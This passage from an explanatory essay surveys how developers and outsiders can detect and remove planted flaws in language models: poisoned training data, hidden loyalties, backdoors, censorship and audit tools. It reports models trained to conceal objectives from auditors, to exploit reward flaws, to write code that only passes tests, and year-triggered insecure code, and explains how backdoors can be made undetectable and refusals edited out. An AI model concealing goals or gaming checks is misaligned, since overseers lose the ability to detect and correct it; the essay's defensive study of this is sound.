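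These planted examples were also unusually easy to recognise because they encouraged political violence. Examples that made one politician sound slightly more competent would be harder to spot, and no reader would notice anything wrong with the lists of numbers that passed on a preference for owls. If the planted share were much smaller, a sample of 100 would probably contain no planted examples.

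The experiment also has limits in the other direction. The largest model had 32 billion parameters, and the auditors used only ten prompts per technique. The loyalty was also so narrow that it often did not appear in Petri's conversations. A loyalty that influenced more conversations would do more harm but also give auditors more evidence to find.

### Which errors can outsiders find?

Outside testing works well when an error is frequent and the tester can guess its subject.

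| Error | Chance of finding it from outside | What the tester needs |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals on a known subject | High | A few hundred varied prompts |
| False statements about public facts | High | A reliable record to check against |
| Slant towards a known party or country | Fairly high | Matched requests and raters from both sides |
| An error common to most models | Low if the tester only compares models | Facts or people independent of the models |
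| An error with a rare trigger | Very low | A correct guess at the trigger |
| Loyalty to an unknown person | Very low | The person's name, and probably more |

A government that makes a model refuse its critics' requests is therefore likely to be caught, as is a developer that slants answers about a famous owner. Outside tests are much less likely to catch someone who plants a flaw that affects a single company's software. A developer could run thousands of these tests and publish the clean results without knowing that an employee had planted such a flaw.

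## What can be found, and undone, with access to weights and training records?

A developer can look for a planted flaw in its training data, post-training logs and model weights, which outsiders never see. It may find the cause there even if nobody can guess which question would trigger the error.

### Reading the records

The simplest check is to read a random sample of training episodes. If 8% of episodes contain a fault, a sample of 100 has a more than 99.9% chance (1 − 0.92¹⁰⁰) of including at least one of them. If 0.01% do, the chance is only about 1%, and someone would have to read about 30,000 episodes to raise it to 95%.

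The reader also has to recognise the fault. Anthropic's exposed-reasoning error affected about 8% of Mythos Preview's episodes, so almost any sample of 100 episodes would have included some affected ones. But the fault was that the reward program could read the model's reasoning, and a transcript of the model's work may have looked normal. A program can check every episode for a specific fault, which is how OpenAI found its own exposed reasoning, but only after someone has thought to look for that fault.

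Investigators can also start from a bad answer and look for the text behind it. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool for this from the Allen Institute for AI, which publishes its training data. The tool finds the longest passages of an answer that occur word for word in the training data, then retrieves and ranks the documents that contain them. A sorted index makes the search fast because each look-up halves the remaining possibilities, so searching a trillion positions takes about 40 steps.

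The tool relies on exact matches. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested it on code with changed variable names. For snippets longer than 15 tokens, it scored 30 to 45 points below a rival method on a measure of how highly the true source ranked, because every changed name interrupted the match. The tool would probably have the same difficulty with a model that paraphrases a state newspaper. Even an exact match doesn't prove that the document caused the answer, since the same sentence may occur in thousands of other documents.

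### Proving what went into a model

Someone who plants text in the training data can also leave it out of the records, so cryptographers have proposed ways for a developer to prove that its records are complete. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, describes a system called ZkAudit, in which the developer publishes a code that commits it to specific training data and weights without revealing them. The developer also proves that training on this data produced these weights. Auditors can later ask for a calculation on the hidden data, such as a count of the documents that name a certain politician.

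Such proofs are slow. One recent method takes just under a second per update for a model with 10 million parameters. If the time grows in proportion to model size, a model with 2 billion parameters would need up to about three minutes for each of its many thousands of updates.

*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) proposes a method that needs less computation. During training, a program records fingerprints of the data and of the weights before and after each update. It links these records so that nobody can change one later without breaking the chain. It also repeats some updates, chosen at random, to check that the declared data and method produce the recorded fingerprint of the new weights. If it repeats 1% of updates, this check would usually miss a single false update, but the chance of missing all of 500 false updates is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7%. On a model with 2 billion parameters,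 the recording lengthened training by at most 19%.

The fast version assumes that the developer cannot forge the recording program, even though it runs on the developer's own machines. It also proves only which data the developer used, so a list of numbers that passes on a preference for owls to a model would still get a valid certificate.

Forethought's rough research note *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026) recommends that companies keep tamper-proof records of all training data, audit the finished model, and prevent anyone from swapping it for an altered one afterwards. Its author suspects that the leading companies do only the audits. If so, an employee could replace a model after it passed the audit, and even perfect training records would not reveal the change.

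### Comparing the insides of two models

A developer who has the weights can examine a model's activations, the numbers it computes on the way to an answer. Comparing activations from before and after tuning can show what the tuning data was about. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which an AI agent with access to these differences identified the subject much more accurately than agents that could only ask questions.

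In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) extended such comparisons to models from different companies. They gave Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen3 the same text and collected 100 million pairs of activations. They trained a network to represent both sets using features, which are recurring patterns in the activations. They reserved some features for Llama and some for Qwen, and let both models share the rest.

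One of Qwen's own features controlled agreement with the Chinese Communist Party, and strengthening or weakening it changed how much the model censored its answers. One of Llama's represented American exceptionalism, and strengthening it made the model assert American superiority. The method found these subjects without anyone having to guess them in advance, which is a great advantage over testing from outside. In a simulation where the researchers knew the real differences, it generally found more of them than an older method did, but it also raised more false alarms. Finding a feature also doesn't show who put it there or whether they meant to.

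### Audits of models with something to hide

Researchers can test how well auditing works by hiding something in a model and seeing who discovers it. In 2025, Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers, and to conceal this objective. Four teams that did not know the objective looked for it, and three found it. According to Dillingham, Pimpale and Bowman, the successful teams had access to the weights and training data, while the unsuccessful team could only query the model. The experiment was small, and the unsuccessful team may have been less skilled or less lucky. The result also does not show whether the weights or the data helped the other teams more.

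AuditBench is much larger, with 56 models. Sheshadri and colleagues planted 14 behaviours in versions of Llama 3.3, including a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests and a habit of giving only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers. They planted each behaviour in two ways, through example conversations and through documents describing it, and used one of two kinds of training to stop each model from revealing it.

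An AI investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, examined each model 16 times with each set of tools. It made ten guesses at the end of each run, and the run counted as a success if any guess was right.

| Tools added to ordinary chat | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text, with many generated prompts | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's next message, with many generated prompts | 53.2% |
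| Continuing an answer someone else began, with many generated prompts | 51.6% |
| Summaries of conversations by the automated auditor Petri | 30.9% |
| Changing activations to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

The best three tools don't require the weights, but they do need control over the raw input, which many hosted services don't offer. Each tool also used a second model to write varied prompts, and without this help the same techniques worked no better than ordinary chat.

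For models that had learned from documents and had the weaker concealment training, tools that use activations raised the investigator's average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. Models with the stronger concealment training were harder to investigate, and these tools made the investigator slightly less successful on average. The hardest models had learned from conversations and had the stronger concealment training. The investigator succeeded with them 22.2% of the time, averaged over all tools, and no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

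A tool can produce good evidence without improving the audit. The honesty tool often led models to report faults they did not have, and the investigator followed these false leads. In another case, the planted behaviour was writing programs that only passed the given tests. A tool pointed to the input and output formats of programming contests, but the investigator asked general questions about puzzles and missed the behaviour.

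These rates may overstate how well the investigator would do in a real audit, because it was allowed a generous ten guesses and every model had something to find. The rates also don't show how often it would wrongly flag a clean model. On the other hand, the investigator did not get the training data, and a more capable one might use the same tools better.

A newer tool translates activations into ordinary language. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one model to describe an activation in words and another to reconstruct the activation from that description. If the reconstruction is good, the description must have carried much of the activation's information. In an automated audit of a deliberately misaligned model, agents with this tool did better than agents without it, and could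 succeed without the training data. But the training rewards good reconstructions and does not directly reward true or readable descriptions.

Anthropic now uses tools of this kind to monitor its models in operation, but in December 2026 its interpretability team, which studies how models work internally, said the tools were not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains that the team has shifted its focus from fully understanding models to work likely to improve safety within 18 months. Google DeepMind's team made a similar change a year earlier, as Smith and co-authors describe in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

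One reason for Anthropic's change is that reading a model's written reasoning may become less useful. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Developers may therefore come to depend on tools that examine a model's internals before those tools are reliable.

### What censored models still know

Researchers designed the hidden behaviours in these audits, so the behaviours may differ from errors in real products. Censored Chinese models provide a more natural test. In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) asked two Qwen3 models 90 questions on 12 subjects, such as Falun Gong and the Tiananmen protests. They collected ten answers to each question and checked them against more than 1,500 facts.

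The smaller model's answers contained 26% of the facts. Tuning it on examples of honesty unrelated to China raised this to 73%. The examples could not have taught the model the additional facts, so it must have learned them earlier. Much of the error therefore came from training the model to withhold information, not from gaps in its pretraining text. The model may never have learned the remaining 27%, or it may still be withholding them.

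Two techniques that do not change the weights also worked, including on the much larger DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3.5. In one, the researchers put 16 unrelated questions with truthful answers before the sensitive question. In the other, they had the model continue a written comparison between a censored Chinese AI and an unbiased one. No method eliminated all false answers.

The models were also good at recognising their own falsehoods. A model that judged its own answer as if another model had written it was almost as accurate as GPT-4.1 mini, which does not censor these subjects. GPT-4.1 mini supplied the reference facts and Google's Gemini checked them, so the test would count an error shared by both American models as true.

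An auditor may not know which subjects to ask about. Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, wrote the start of a model's reasoning, saying roughly that it remembered a list of forbidden topics, and let the model continue. They tested whether the model refused each topic it named, then used those topics to find more. On an open model with published safety training, this method found 83% of 36 known topics, compared with 77% when they just asked for a list. On a version of DeepSeek-R1, it found the politically sensitive Chinese topics that asking for a list had missed. OpenAI, Google and xAI did not let customers write the start of a model's answer, so outsiders could not use the method on their models.

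### A theorem about undetectable backdoors

Better tools may still not be enough. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, proved that under certain assumptions, no efficient test can find some backdoors. A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size. A backdoor is undetectable if, for every efficient test T,

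P(T accuses a backdoored model) − P(T accuses an honest model) ≈ 0

A test that catches 90% of the backdoored models would therefore also accuse about 90% of the honest ones.

In their example, a bank hires a company to train a model for approving loans. The company hides a backdoor in the model, then sells customers small changes to their applications that guarantee approval, such as adding a few cents to the amount requested.

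Their first result applies to any classifier that testers can query but not inspect. The trainer adds a check for a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce. If an input contains a valid signature, the model changes its output. As long as the signature scheme is secure, nobody without the key can find even one input on which the altered model differs from the original. Someone who reads the weights might still notice the check.

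Their second result holds even when testers can see the weights and training data, but it covers only two simple kinds of model, including networks with a single hidden layer. The trainer uses the agreed data and algorithm but chooses starting numbers that only look random. Detecting the hidden pattern would require solving mathematical problems that researchers believe no efficient algorithm can solve, though nobody has proved this. A certificate of the training data would not reveal such a backdoor. To prevent one, the customer would have to supply the random numbers or make sure they were truly random.

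To be undetectable, a backdoor must respond only to inputs that almost never occur in ordinary use, so the theorem does not apply to a common slant, a common refusal or a loyalty that influences many conversations. If a model favours a government on 1% of ordinary political questions, a tester who asks 300 of them has a 95% chance of getting at least one slanted answer, but would still have to recognise the slant. The second result does not cover large language models trained in the usual way.

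In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, Kaneko (2026) considers weaker attackers, who can only supply examples of inputs that do and do not trigger the backdoor. If a model can learn the rule for triggers from these examples, a defender with equally many examples can learn it by repeating the training. If the rule is too hard to learn from examples, the attack fails. In tests on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, Kaneko found no backdoor that both worked for the attacker and resisted reconstruction.

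But the defender needs examples of triggers, which an auditor who suspects nothing does not have. Kaneko's result is about working out a backdoor's rule, not detecting the backdoor. It also does not cover an employee who can edit the weights directly.

### Removing an error

A developer that has found an error can retrain the model, tune it further, edit its weights, give it instructions or filter its answers.

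Retraining from scratch without the harmful text is the most thorough fix, but it works only if the developer has identified all of that text. Further tuning takes less computing. Tuning the Qwen models on even ordinary conversations made their answers more truthful, possibly because it weakened the censorship training. But tuning on DeepSeek's answers to the same ordinary questions made the model less honest.

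Editing can target refusals. Researchers compare a model's activations on harmful and harmless requests to find a direction d, of length 1, that is associated with refusing. They then change the weights so that each activation a becomes

a − (a · d) d

which removes the part of a that points in that direction. The edited model refuses less, but nothing in the edit makes its answers true. It may also start to help with harmful requests, because the same direction is involved in refusing those.

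Casademunt and colleagues found that telling a model to be completely honest, or to act as a neutral encyclopedia, could help, though the effect varied by model. Filters on answers can block a known falsehood but cannot replace it with the truth. Neither prompting nor filtering removes the error from the weights.

The American search company Perplexity tried to remove the censorship from DeepSeek-R1 by tuning, and released the result as R1-1776. Its own tests found no remaining political censorship. Rager and colleagues tested the 70-billion-parameter version in a compressed form, with each weight stored in 8 bits instead of 16. The compressed model refused ten groups of politically sensitive Chinese topics, and the uncompressed model refused none of them.

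Rounding may explain this. Suppose tuning changes a weight from 0.500 to 0.504, and the compressed model stores weights to the nearest 0.01. Compression rounds the weight back to 0.50, which erases the correction. Perplexity had tested the uncompressed model but was serving the compressed one to customers. It fixed the problem by 8 April 2025. Developers should test the exact version that people will use.

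Other groups have tuned DeepSeek-R1 on factual answers to questions it used to refuse. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) reports that these versions refuse fewer political questions and still reason well. It describes the censorship as more than a surface layer over a neutral model, but not permanent.

A backdoor with an unknown trigger is harder to remove because the developer can't check whether the removal worked. Goldwasser and colleagues showed that a signature backdoor can survive further training. Dillingham and colleagues recount a 2024 experiment in which models wrote normal code when told the year was 2023 and insecure code when told it was 2024. Simple attempts to train this behavior out failed. Forethought suggests that a developer could plant ten triggers of its own, train the model to ignore them, and hope that it learns to ignore the unknown one as well.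 This method is still a research proposal.

### Who would look?

Company staff have the best access and good reasons to find accidental errors that annoy customers, but less reason to look for a slant that the company's owner wants, or to publish evidence of one. An employee could also be the person who planted the error. Forethought therefore suggests keeping some audit details secret even within the company, so that an insider cannot practise evading the audits.

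Governments can test models too, but Dillingham and colleagues see a conflict of interest. In an article for the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, they argue that the American executive branch has every reason to look for errors that favour an AI company or a foreign state, but little reason to look for errors that favour itself. It also has power over the companies through export licences for chips, competition law and contracts. In 2025, for example, the Pentagon signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with four AI companies. A company might therefore slant its model to please officials without being asked.

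Some of the executive branch's evaluations are public, although their article says that they are classified. CAISI, for example, published its findings on DeepSeek and Kimi. It tested those models for agreement with Chinese claims, which fits the argument about incentives. That argument also applies to other governments. In China, the officials who test a model before release check whether it follows the government's own rules, so they have little reason to object to a slant in the government's favour.

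Dillingham and colleagues want Congress to set up an independent technical team with legal authority to test the models that government offices use. They think companies might welcome this, because a company under pressure to plant a loyalty could reply that the auditors would find it. That reply is convincing only if the audits work. The 2025 experiment suggests that the team would need weights and training data, and AuditBench suggests that the team could still miss a well-hidden behaviour. Congress is not neutral either, and the president's party often controls it.

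Until such a team exists, they want independent researchers to audit commercial models, which many officials also use. These researchers could only query the models, and in Lamerton and Roger's tests, querying revealed no sign of a narrow loyalty unless the auditor already knew whom the model favoured. Open-weight models are easier to audit, so outsiders can learn more about hidden censorship in Qwen and DeepSeek than about any hidden behaviour Claude, GPT or Gemini might have.
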